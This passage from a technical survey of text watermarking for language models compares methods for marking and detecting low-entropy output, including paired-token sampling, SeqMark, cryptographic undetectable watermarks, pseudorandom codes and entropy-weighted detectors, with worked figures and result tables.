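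Pairing did not slow generation in this test. Generating 1,000 tokens took 0.79 seconds with paired SynthID-Text and 0.86 seconds with the ordinary version. If a processor handled the candidates one at a time, TTMark would take about (m + 1)/2 times as long as normal, or about 25 times for 50 candidates. A graphics chip avoids much of this slowdown because it spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and it can read them once for all the candidates. TTMark also runs the watermarking calculation only once for every two tokens. The amount of computation still grows with the number of candidates, so TTMark relies on truncation, which also removes some of the entropy it needs.

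Edits can break up the pairs. If someone deletes the first token of a text, a detector that counts pairs from the start will get every pair wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote a second detector that searches for the best alignment. At each token, it either accepts the pair ending there or skips the token and subtracts a penalty of 5 from the score. This search also raises the scores of unwatermarked text, so the usual formula no longer gives the false positive rate, and the threshold has to be set by testing on unwatermarked text.

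With this detector, the paired watermarks were more robust than the single-token ones. After GPT-5 mini rephrased 30 per cent of each passage, the detector found SynthID-Text in 72.3 per cent of passages with pairs and 59.0 per cent without. Pairing raised detection of the other two watermarks by 16 and 19 percentage points. The gains were similar when part of each passage was translated into another language and back. These figures use a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, 100 times as high as in the main table. TTMark uses pairs by default because blocks of three are more sensitive to such edits and require more predictions.

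Pairing also helped the detector find a watermarked passage inside a longer document. With Llama and SynthID-Text, the share of passages it missed fell from 23 to 5 per cent. Quality scores for summaries and translations barely changed. Chen and colleagues did not test detection on code or mathematics, where near-certain tokens are most common.

### SeqMark: choosing whole sentences by meaning

A translation must keep the original's meaning, but there are usually several good ways to word it. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*, by Le, Ritter and Goyal, introduces SeqMark, which treats each sentence as one choice. SeqMark samples complete sentences from the model and checks them, so it doesn't have to list every possible sentence.

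SeqMark builds on SemStamp, an earlier watermark for whole sentences. SemStamp uses an embedding model to turn each sentence into a vector that represents its meaning. Random planes divide the space of vectors into regions, and a hash of the previous sentence decides which regions are green. SemStamp samples sentences until one falls in a green region or it runs out of attempts. The detector counts the green sentences.

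This works in open-ended writing, where the next sentence could be about many things. In translation, it leads to what Le and colleagues call region collapse. Good translations of the same sentence have almost the same meaning, so they tend to fall in the same region. If that region is red, the software has to output a bad translation or leave the sentence unmarked. If it is green, an unwatermarked translation would also pass the test.

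This happens because the chance that a random plane through the origin separates two vectors is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Among 100 good translations, the average cosine similarity was 0.97, an angle of about 14 degrees, so each plane separates two such translations only about 8 per cent of the time. Another version, k-SemStamp, groups sentences into clusters by meaning and has the same problem.

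SeqMark corrects this by removing what the good answers have in common.

1. It draws 50 likely sentences from the model at a low temperature.
2. It averages their vectors.
3. It subtracts the average from the vector of each candidate sentence, leaving only how that sentence differs from the others.
4. It divides these differences into red and green regions, and draws sentences until it finds a green one.

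After the subtraction, the average similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.01, an angle of about 89 degrees, so each plane separates two translations about half the time.

The next table compares SeqMark with SWEET and SemStamp on three tasks, using models with 7 billion parameters. Each cell gives the quality score, followed by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of watermarked texts detected. Quality is the pass rate for code and COMET, an automatic score, for the other tasks.

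| Task | No watermark | SWEET | SemStamp | SeqMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating German sentences | 87.4 | 87.2; 39.5 | 87.4; 65.9 | 87.1; 77.1 |
| Summarising news | 69.0 | 68.7; 51.1 | 68.7; 60.4 | 68.5; 89.7 |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 33.8 | 33.2; 70.2 | 34.2; 69.2 | 33.6; 80.7 |

SeqMark had the highest F1 on every task and lost little quality, but F1 does not show its very high false positive rate. If the tests used equal numbers of human and watermarked texts, SeqMark's detector wrongly flagged 23 to 27 per cent of the human ones. A single sentence gives only one yes/no result, so if a quarter of the regions are green, a quarter of human sentences will pass by chance. At that share, the detector would need eight green sentences in a row to get below the false positive rate for z = 4.

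SeqMark is therefore more useful for longer texts. On paragraphs of eight to ten translated sentences, it detected all the watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. SemStamp detected 30 per cent, the ordinary green list 11 per cent and SWEET 10 per cent.

Le and colleagues say token watermarks do poorly because they use token-level entropy, which they say underestimates the entropy of the full response because it follows only one possible text. But by the chain rule, the token-level entropies along a randomly sampled text add up, on average, to the entropy of the full response. SeqMark more likely does better because its detector adds up one score per sentence, which avoids the noise from dozens of near-certain tokens.

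SeqMark's detector needs the original model and the prompt, and it must reproduce exactly the samples that SeqMark averaged during generation. A faster version uses a small network trained to predict the average from the prompt. This version doesn't need the original model, but it lowers F1 on translation from 80.2 to 71.4 and the COMET score from 85.0 to 84.4.

The scheme is also not distortion-free. If one translation has 90 per cent of the probability and falls in a red region, the software keeps rejecting it in favour of less likely ones. SeqMark is vulnerable to paraphrasing too, because it deliberately puts similar sentences in different regions, so a slight rewording can turn a green sentence red. Le and colleagues found that the paraphrasing software in their preliminary test often produced poor text, but a better paraphraser could remove the mark.

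### Gathering entropy before marking

Cryptographers have also used pooled entropy to hide the watermark from everyone without the key. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, call a watermark undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the watermarked model from the original without the key, even after many queries with prompts of the tester's choice. Undetectability is stronger than the per-response guarantee because it also covers repeated requests, so a user who sends one prompt thousands of times should notice nothing unusual.

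The scheme uses the binary sampling rule described earlier, but it waits before applying it.

1. The software writes the start of the response with ordinary random sampling and adds up the surprisal of what it has written.
2. When the total reaches λ (lambda) bits, it saves this opening as a seed. A bit is 0.69 nats, and cryptographers often set λ to 128.
3. It applies the binary rule to every later digit, computing the keyed number from the secret key, the seed and the digit's position.

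An opening with 128 bits of surprisal has a probability of at most 1 in 2¹²⁸, so in practice the model never writes it twice. The software therefore never reuses a keyed number, and without the key these numbers look random. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. These are called one-way functions, and most of modern cryptography also assumes they exist.

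In the made-up report of 200 coin flips, the first 128 flips supply the seed and the other 72 can carry the mark. The masked Gumbel watermark with a three-token context could use at most four flips. In text made of 99:1 choices, though, the software would write about 1,600 tokens before it had enough surprisal to start marking.

The detector doesn't know where the opening ended, so it tries every possible end point. It flags the text if the score for the remaining digits is more than λ standard deviations above the average. With λ at 128, the threshold is a z-score of 128 instead of 4. This makes false positives negligible but requires a lot of entropy, on the order of λ√L bits for a text of L binary digits.

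*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives the exact requirement, about 11.5 × λ√L bits of surprisal, for a version that survives cropping. If each token takes 17 binary digits and has one bit of surprisal, the guarantee applies only after about 37 million tokens. A provider could keep the long seed and use a much lower threshold, which would detect shorter texts but allow more false positives.

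The version that survives cropping starts a new seed whenever enough surprisal has accumulated, so the watermark can be detected in any unbroken passage that is long enough. It does not survive scattered changes. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking for AI-generated content, explains that changing any token in the seed removes the mark that depends on it.

Users can also remove any undetectable watermark if they can specify how a response begins. They request one token, add it to the specified beginning, and repeat until the text is complete. This works because an undetectable scheme cannot noticeably change the probabilities of a single next token. Christ and colleagues estimated that producing 8,000 tokens this way with GPT-4 would have cost about $960 in 2023, compared with $0.48 for an ordinary request.

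The binary sampling rule was run on a real model in the 2023 comparison of token counts. But *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) said the undetectable scheme lacked experimental validation and suggested that slow generation might make it impractical.

*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes a related scheme that has been implemented. Anyone can check the watermark, but only the provider can create it. The software writes an opening and digitally signs it with a private key. It then encodes the signature in the following text, one bit per block of tokens, by redrawing each block until its hash matches the required bit. Readers check the signature with a public key.

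This scheme pools entropy within each block. A near-certain block has only one likely hash, which is wrong half the time, so the software adds an error-correcting code that can repair a limited number of wrong bits. Longer blocks are less likely to be near-certain, but the whole signature then takes more text. A 300-bit signature in blocks of 16 tokens would take 4,800 tokens, before adding the bits for error correction. The mark survives only if a long enough passage remains unchanged.

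### Pseudorandom codes

To survive scattered edits, an undetectable watermark needs a signal that is spread throughout the text and doesn't depend on a single seed. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) provides such a signal with a pseudorandom code, which is an error-correcting code whose codewords (the strings of bits that represent messages) look random to anyone without the key. The software draws a new codeword for each response and uses its bits instead of random ones when it writes the text.

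The secret structure consists of parity checks. Each check covers a few positions in the codeword, where the number of ones must be even. A random string passes about half the checks, while a codeword with a moderate number of errors passes noticeably more.

Near-certain text contains errors in the codeword even before anyone edits it. If the next binary digit is a 99:1 choice, choosing it is equivalent to flipping a fair coin 2 per cent of the time and writing the likely digit the other 98 per cent. The software can replace only the coin flip with the codeword's bit, so the digit matches the codeword 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

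The parity checks magnify this weakness. If each bit is wrong with probability η (eta), a check on t positions passes with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2η)ᵗ / 2

With three positions and 10 per cent errors, a check holds about 76 per cent of the time. With 49 per cent errors, it holds 50.0004 per cent of the time, and the detector would need about 250 billion checks to reach a z-score of 4. Checks on fewer positions would give a stronger signal, but an outsider could find them by trying every combination. Christ and Gunn therefore let the number of positions in each check grow slowly with the length of the codeword.

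They prove that the watermark is undetectable if learning parity with noise is hard enough. This is the problem of finding hidden bits from many sums of those bits when some of the sums are wrong. If the text has enough entropy, the watermark survives cropping and the random replacement of binary digits, as long as the share replaced is fixed and below one half. It also survives random deletions if the text has few repeated words. These guarantees cover random changes to binary digits, which do not correspond closely to a person replacing words.

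*Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) reports the first test on a real model. It concludes that the scheme is impractical because it severely harms text quality and corrects too few errors for reliable detection when tokens have low entropy. Newer codes are designed for more realistic edits. For example, the code in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) is meant to withstand a small number of arbitrary edits, even by someone who knows the secret key.

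### One bit of entropy in some of the tokens

Christ and Gunn's scheme needs more entropy when it converts tokens from a large vocabulary into bits. Mazor and colleagues avoid this by using a secret hash to assign each token a single bit.

1. The software draws two candidates from the model's next-token distribution.
2. If their hashes differ, it writes the candidate whose hash matches the next bit of the codeword.
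3. If their hashes are the same, it picks one of the two at random.

This resembles a single match in SynthID-Text's tournament, with a codeword bit determining the winner. If a token has at least one bit of surprisal, its probability is at most one half, so the two candidates differ at least half the time. Different candidates have different hashes half the time. The codeword bit therefore determines the result in at least a quarter of cases and matches by chance in half of the others, so the winner's hash matches the bit at least five eighths of the time.

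If 10 per cent of tokens have this much surprisal and the rest are certain, about 51.25 per cent of the hashes match the codeword. In theory, a long enough codeword can survive the resulting error rate of 48.75 per cent, but the calculation for parity checks suggests that it could have to be very long.

The scheme uses one hash function for an entire codeword, so that a deleted token does not cause the detector to use the wrong hash function for everything after it. But errors are then no longer independent. If a passage keeps choosing between the same two words and both have the same hash, none of those choices can help embed the watermark. The next codeword uses a new hash function, which may give the two words different hashes.

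The proof for random substitutions uses the same kind of assumption as Christ and Gunn's. For the mark to survive random deletions too, the proof requires either an extra assumption about the text or a stronger code than anyone has built. Under a less established assumption, the mark can also survive deliberate edits to a small share of the text, wherever they occur. Mazor and colleagues prove these results but report no test on a real model.

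The table compares the four cryptographic schemes.

| Scheme | Entropy needed | Main assumption | Changes it survives | Run on a real model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed from the opening (2023) | Enough in one unbroken passage | One-way functions exist | Cropping | Sampling rule only |
| Signature in hashed blocks (2023) | Some in nearly every block | Secure signatures and hashes | Cropping | Yes |
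| Pseudorandom code on binary digits (2024) | High, in a fixed share of tokens | Learning parity with noise is hard | Cropping and random substitutions; deletions in varied text | Yes, with poor results |
| Pseudorandom code on hashed tokens (2026) | One bit, in a fixed share of tokens | Learning parity with noise is hard | Random substitutions; deletions under further assumptions | No |

### When the whole answer is nearly certain

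Pooling cannot help if the whole response is also nearly certain. The earlier limit on whole responses applies to every distortion-free watermark, and Christ and colleagues prove a further limit for undetectable ones. A response with 10 bits of surprisal appears about once in 1,024 attempts. Someone who sends the same prompt 100,000 times will see it about 98 times, which is enough to notice if the watermark has doubled its frequency or made it disappear. An undetectable watermark must therefore leave such common responses almost entirely unmarked. Nobody could send enough prompts to measure the frequency of a response with 128 bits of surprisal.

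This limit holds even when the average entropy is high. Suppose a model answers "Yes" 99 per cent of the time and otherwise writes a random string of 10,000 bits. The average entropy is about 100 bits, but an undetectable watermark can mark only about 1 per cent of the responses.

If a user asks only which state Mount Whitney is in, truncation will probably leave TTMark with one candidate. SeqMark's 50 samples will all be "California", so subtracting their average leaves nothing to divide into regions. The answer will end long before the scheme that gathers entropy has collected 128 bits. A longer answer of the same kind, such as the first 200 digits of pi, has more tokens but still offers almost no choice.

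## Detectors that take account of entropy

The standard detectors for the green list and the Gumbel watermark give every token the same weight, even though near-certain tokens add mostly noise. Better token weights require no change to how the model generates text, so a provider can apply them to text it has already watermarked.

Suppose a text has 500 tokens. Fifty are fair choices between two tokens, and the other 450 are two-way choices in which one token has a probability of 99.9 per cent. Under the Gumbel watermark, a fair choice raises the average score by 0.5 and a near-certain choice raises it by about 0.007. With equal weights, the average z-score is

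z = (50 × 0.5 + 450 × 0.007) / √500 = 1.3

If the detector ignores the near-certain tokens, it is

z = (50 × 0.5) / √50 = 3.5

Discarding nine tenths of the text nearly triples the z-score. If the detector weighted every token equally, a text of the same kind would have to be almost eight times as long to reach a z-score of 3.5.

More generally, let dᵢ be the average increase in token i's score, in standard deviations, and wᵢ its weight. The average z-score is then Σ wᵢdᵢ / √(Σ wᵢ²), which is largest when each wᵢ is proportional to dᵢ. Since dᵢ is roughly proportional to the token's entropy, entropy is a natural weight. In this example, no weighting can raise the average z-score much above 3.5, because the text has only 50 fair choices and reaching 4 would take 64.

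### EWD: a weight for every token

SWEET's detector in effect uses two weights, 1 for tokens above its entropy threshold and 0 for the others. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, object that someone has to choose the threshold by studying human-written code, and that tokens just above it count as much as very uncertain ones. Their detector, EWD, gives each token a weight that rises continuously with its spike entropy and is close to zero when the token is certain. It adds up the weights of the green tokens and computes

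z = (Σ wᵢ over green tokens − γ Σ wᵢ) / √(γ(1 − γ) Σ wᵢ²)

With equal weights, this is the ordinary green-list formula. The weights come from running a language model over the text and do not depend on the secret key. Each token in human-written text is therefore still green with probability γ, whatever its weight, so the false positive rate stays about the same.

Lu and colleagues estimated miss rates for low-entropy texts of 200 tokens, using γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and a detection threshold of z = 2. The estimates were 84.1 per cent for the ordinary detector, 41.7 per cent for SWEET's and 33.4 per cent for EWD. These figures are probably too high, because the calculation treats the spike-entropy bound as the actual share of green tokens, and that bound is too low when one token is much more likely than the others. The threshold is also lenient, with a false positive rate of 2.28 per cent. SWEET's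 detector kept only about 24 of the 200 tokens, and by the same calculation it would miss about 98 per cent of the texts at z = 4.

In the CATMARK experiments described earlier, EWD detected 82 per cent of green-list programs on HumanEval, compared with 21 per cent for the ordinary detector.

### The Bayes-rule detector: evidence from surprising tokens

Entropy measures how much a watermark could have influenced a token, but not how much it probably did. If the model gives a red token a probability of 99 per cent and the text contains a green token instead, that is strong evidence of a green-list watermark. Yet EWD gives the position almost no weight because its entropy is low. *Low-Entropy Watermark Detection via Bayes' Rule Derived Detector* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports many such tokens in watermarked programs generated by StarCoder2-7B.

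Their detector compares the probability of each token with and without the watermark and adds up the logarithms of the ratios. If G is the total probability of the green tokens, the score is

δ − ln(1 − G + Ge^δ) for a green token, and −ln(1 − G + Ge^δ) for a red one

The table gives the scores for δ = 2 when one of the two possible tokens is green and the other is red.

| Choice | Token in the text | Score |
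|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | Green | +0.57 |
| 50:50 | Red | −1.43 |
| 99:1, unlikely token green | Unlikely (green) | +1.94 |
| 99:1, unlikely token green | Likely (red) | −0.06 |
| 99:1, likely token green | Likely (green) | +0.01 |
| 99:1, likely token green | Unlikely (red) | −1.99 |

An unexpected green token counts more than three times as much as a green token in a fair choice. With linear weights, EWD would count it about a twenty-third as much.

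The difference is greatest in a text made entirely of 99:1 choices. Every token has the same entropy, so EWD weights them all equally and needs the same 13,800 tokens as the ordinary detector. By a rough calculation, the Bayes-rule detector would need about 400 to reach the same threshold, if it has the model's exact probabilities and unwatermarked text also follows them.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for a given model and prompt, no other detector catches more watermarked text at the same false positive rate. The proof treats unwatermarked text as if the model had written it. They acknowledge that this is an approximation. It affects false positives because people use words the model finds unlikely more often than the model does, and each of these words can move the score by about 2 in either direction. If a person picks the less likely token in 100 choices with 99:1 odds, those tokens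 alone give the total score a standard deviation of about 14. A formula based on the model's own text would underestimate that variation, so a provider has to set the threshold using samples of human writing. That threshold may not suit a different kind of writer.

In tests on the code benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, with both the ordinary green list and SWEET, the detector detected up to 50 per cent more programs than the best alternative. On school-level mathematics problems, the detection rate rose from below 60 per cent to above 90 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

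### TextSeal: weights from a small model

EWD and the Bayes-rule detector were designed for the green list, but entropy weights also work for distortion-free watermarks. TextSeal multiplies each token's Gumbel score by

w = 0.1 + 0.9 × (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)

where H is the entropy at that position, and H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest values in the text. The least uncertain token thus has a weight of 0.1 and the most uncertain a weight of 1. In the 500-token example, these weights would give the Gumbel watermark an average z-score of 3.4, close to the best possible.

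However, the scale depends on a single extreme token. If the same text contained one token with an entropy of 5 nats, the weight of each fair choice would fall from 1 to 0.22, only about twice that of a near-certain token. Taking the square root of entropy would reduce this effect. Sander and colleagues tested for traces of the watermark in a model trained on TextSeal's output, and square-root weights gave stronger evidence than linear ones. The p-value was about 10⁻¹¹⁰ with square-root weights and 10⁻⁸⁴ with equal weights.

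An auxiliary model computes the entropies in one pass over the text, and it may be much smaller than the model that generated the text. The next table compares three options on answers generated by Qwen3.5-27B. An increase of 1 in the evidence column means a p-value ten times smaller.

| Model used for the weights | Median evidence (−log₁₀ p) | Time per token | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 4.8 | 0.007 ms | None |
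| 0.8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits | 6.2 | 0.115 ms | 1.4 GB |
| The full 27-billion-parameter model | 8.2 | 0.213 ms | 50.1 GB |

Evidence grows roughly in proportion to length, so using the small model's weights adds about as much evidence as making the text 30 per cent longer, and using the full model's weights adds about as much as making it 70 per cent longer.

TextSeal converts a weighted total into a p-value using a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance as the total for unwatermarked text. A normal distribution would understate how often high totals occur by chance. Sander and colleagues tested this on one million unwatermarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, using the 0.8-billion-parameter model for the weights, and report that the false positive rate never exceeded the intended level. A million passages is enough to check a rate of 1 in 10,000, which should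 produce about 100 false positives, but not a rate of 1 in a million. The passages were also all Wikipedia prose, which repeats itself less than code does.

The 63.3 per cent detection rate in TextSeal's multilingual test came from answers that averaged only 150 tokens. Length doesn't explain the differences in detection between languages, since the Japanese answers were the longest and the hardest to detect.

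*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a second Meta paper, extends the comparison to other watermarks and presents a successor to TextSeal that merges its two keys into one. In its tests, entropy weighting improved every watermark without changing the watermarks' ranking. The gains were 4 to 23 percentage points on 200-token explanations in ordinary prose. Watermarks in code remained harder to detect. With equal weights, TextSeal2's detector caught 55 per cent of answers to MBPP programming problems at 256 tokens.

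### Estimating entropy without the prompt

Running a language model makes detection slower. At the speeds in the table, checking a million 400-token texts would take about 47 minutes with equal weights, 13 hours with the small model and 24 hours with the full one. But the detector is easier to share than SWEET's, because outsiders need only a small public model, not the one that wrote the text.

The missing prompt is a harder problem, as it was for SWEET, because a token that the prompt made nearly certain can look uncertain without it. With entropy weights, such mistakes weaken detection but don't cause false positives. Sander and colleagues point out that the weights are computed without the key, so the test remains valid with any auxiliary model. Suppose the auxiliary model treats 90 of the 450 near-certain tokens in the example as fair choices. If the detector gives those 90 tokens the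 same weight as the 50 real choices, the average z-score falls from 3.5 to 2.2, still above the 1.3 from weighting all tokens equally.

The Bayes-rule detector depends more heavily on accurate probabilities. A name that the prompt made certain can appear to have a probability of only 1 per cent when the detector lacks the prompt. It would then score almost 2 if it was green and almost −2 if it was red, though neither score would reflect the watermark. Huang and colleagues suggest using a smaller model and a generic prompt when the originals are unavailable.

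Bahri and Wieting describe the same difficulty with detectors that measure how probable a text is under a model. The correct probability is an average over all the prompts people might have used, but researchers usually calculate the probability with an empty prompt, as Bahri and Wieting did.

### Why detectors count repeated phrases once

A repeated phrase gets the same score each time, which can push unwatermarked text over the threshold, as in the earlier example of an article about Barack Obama.

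Suppose a person writes a 300-token text in which a phrase with ten scored tokens appears 15 times and the other 150 tokens never repeat. The Gumbel watermark's detector assumes that the total score has a variance of 300, but the actual variance is 10 × 15² + 150 = 2,400, so the standard deviation is about 2.8 times what the detector assumes. At a threshold of z = 4, the false positive rate is then about 8 per cent rather than 3 in 100,000. Tables, legal boilerplate and code with standard headers can all repeat this heavily.

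Scoring each distinct pair of context and token only once, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended, leaves 160 scores in this example. Skipping the other 140 loses no real evidence, because they are repeats. But repetitive text has fewer places for the watermark's signal. With a context of three tokens, Sander and colleagues found that 16 per cent of positions in long reasoning about everyday questions repeated an earlier context, as did 34 per cent in reasoning about MBPP problems.

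Some of that loss is avoidable. The Gumbel watermark in effect chooses the token with the shortest random waiting time. The other candidates' remaining waiting times are then statistically as good as new random ones, so the software can continue from them when the context returns, instead of switching to unwatermarked sampling. In the MBPP reasoning, this raised detection by 7.6 percentage points at 512 tokens. The method comes from AutoMark, an earlier watermark.

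### Signature filtering: deleting unhelpful phrases

*Signature filtering* (Hong, Chen and Yu, 2026) improves detection without a language model by deleting phrases that tend to hide the watermark.

1. It runs the ordinary test and flags the text if the score is high enough.
2. If the score is too low, it deletes the tokens covered by a stored list of short phrases, called a signature.
3. It repeats the test on what remains, provided that at least 30 tokens are left.

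An optimisation program chooses which phrases to delete, aiming to make as many training texts as possible detectable. In one example, filtering raised a watermarked passage's z-score from 1.63 to 6.67 and an unwatermarked one's from −0.14 to 1.66.

In the headline results, detection rates rose from 8–31 per cent to 78–99 per cent. But the best figures on the largest test come from a setting in which the program learned signatures from every text it was later tested on. The next table compares that setting with one in which it learned a single signature from 1,000 texts and applied it to 50,000. The text came from OPT-1.3B with weak watermarks, and each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false positive rate.

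| Watermark and text | No filter | Learned from all 50,000 | Learned from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, Python code | 10%; 0% | 99%; 4% | 89%; 1% |
| Green list, web text | 9%; 0% | 99%; 17% | 83%; 6% |
| Gumbel, Python code | 31%; 0% | 78%; 0% | 32%; 0% |

The filter learned from 1,000 texts still helps the green list a great deal on code, but it barely helps the Gumbel watermark. It also produces many more false positives than the 3 in 100,000 expected at z = 4. Hong and colleagues argue that deleting tokens leaves the error rate unchanged if the choice of phrases is independent of the tokens' colours. But their program uses the secret key to learn which phrases are often red. If human-written text contains the same phrases, the filter removes red tokens from it too, which raises the green share.

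Lowering the threshold also catches more watermarked text but produces more false positives. If z-scores vary by the same amount in watermarked and unwatermarked text, accepting a 1 per cent false positive rate would by itself raise detection on code from 10 to about 65 per cent. Filtering therefore accounts for roughly 24 points of the rise to 89 per cent. On web text, accepting a 17 per cent false positive rate would by itself raise detection to about 96 per cent, so almost none of the filtered detector's gain there is due to the filter.

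A provider has to learn new signatures whenever it changes the key. Learning each one takes about five seconds for the green list and a minute for the Gumbel watermark.

### When a plain sum is enough

Adding scores equally is sometimes the best available method. A recent analysis of this question concerns textGrain, the watermark that OpenAI announced on 5 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's API customers could switch it on immediately and that ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU would carry it within weeks. With a target false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector catches about 80 per cent of 200-token passages. Fan Xiaoli (樊晓丽, 2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, reports that detection is noticeably worse for mathematics and formulas, where the model has few alternatives.

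textGrain limits how much of each token's entropy the key can determine and leaves the rest to ordinary randomness, so that repeated answers can differ. It divides the vocabulary into blocks, gives each block a keyed score in each of several columns, and uses one column to choose the next token through a transport plan similar to HeavyWater's. Its detector adds up the resulting scores with equal weights.

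Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, studied how much text detection requires as tokens become nearly certain. Let Δ be the probability of writing anything other than the top token. With a fixed number of columns, the number of tokens needed by the best textGrain detector grows as 1/Δ², compared with 1/Δ for the best detector of the Gumbel watermark. If the top token has a 99% chance, this means 10,000 tokens for textGrain and 100 for Gumbel, ignoring constants and logarithms.

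An equal-weight sum also needs about 1/Δ² tokens, which is the best possible for textGrain with a fixed number of columns, but not for the Gumbel watermark. Adding columns makes textGrain easier to detect until there are about 1/Δ of them, but an equal-weight sum can't take advantage of this. Even with a fixed number of columns, the sum's miss rate falls more slowly than the best possible rate as the text grows. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose a test that looks for an excess of high scores at several scales and doesn't need to know the model's probabilities. They prove that the text length it needs grows as slowly as possible as Δ shrinks, and that its miss rate falls as fast as possible as the text grows.

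These results don't count against entropy weighting, because the analysis assumes that all tokens in a text are about equally uncertain, which would make the weights nearly equal. The weights help on real text because it mixes uncertain and near-certain tokens.

### Adding a classifier

A detector can also use evidence that does not depend on the key. Bahri and Wieting combined watermark scores with the output of a classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They trained the classifier to distinguish one model's unwatermarked answers from answers by people and by another model. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to set the weight of each score.

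On the 20 per cent of prompts with the lowest entropy, accuracy rose from 75 per cent with the watermark alone to over 95 per cent with both. The models had to write at least 250 tokens for every prompt, even when a short answer would have been enough, so the test covers long answers with relatively little entropy but not one-line answers such as the name of a state.

This improvement is consistent with the earlier limits, which apply to detectors with a low false positive rate for every possible text. A classifier only needs a low average rate over a sample of human writing. The earlier model gives one answer 90 per cent of the time, and under those limits a detector could catch at most 11 per cent of its responses at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. If only one person in 200 would write the common answer, a classifier can flag that answer every time and catch 90 per cent of the model's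 responses with a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent, even if the model has no watermark. However, it also wrongly flags everyone who writes the common answer themselves.

The classifier's false positive rate is also only an estimate from past samples. It can rise on text about a new subject or from a group of writers whose style resembles the model's, whereas a test based on the key requires no assumption about style.

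Bahri and Wieting also tested a cascade, which checks the watermark first and runs the classifier only if the watermark score is too low to decide. This saves computing time because many watermarked texts never reach the classifier. But human texts usually have low watermark scores, so the classifier judges almost all of them, and its errors largely determine how many are wrongly flagged. An accuracy of 95 per cent would be far too low for screening large collections. In the earlier example of a million documents, of which 1,000 are watermarked, flagging 5 per cent of the human texts would produce about 50,000 false alarms.
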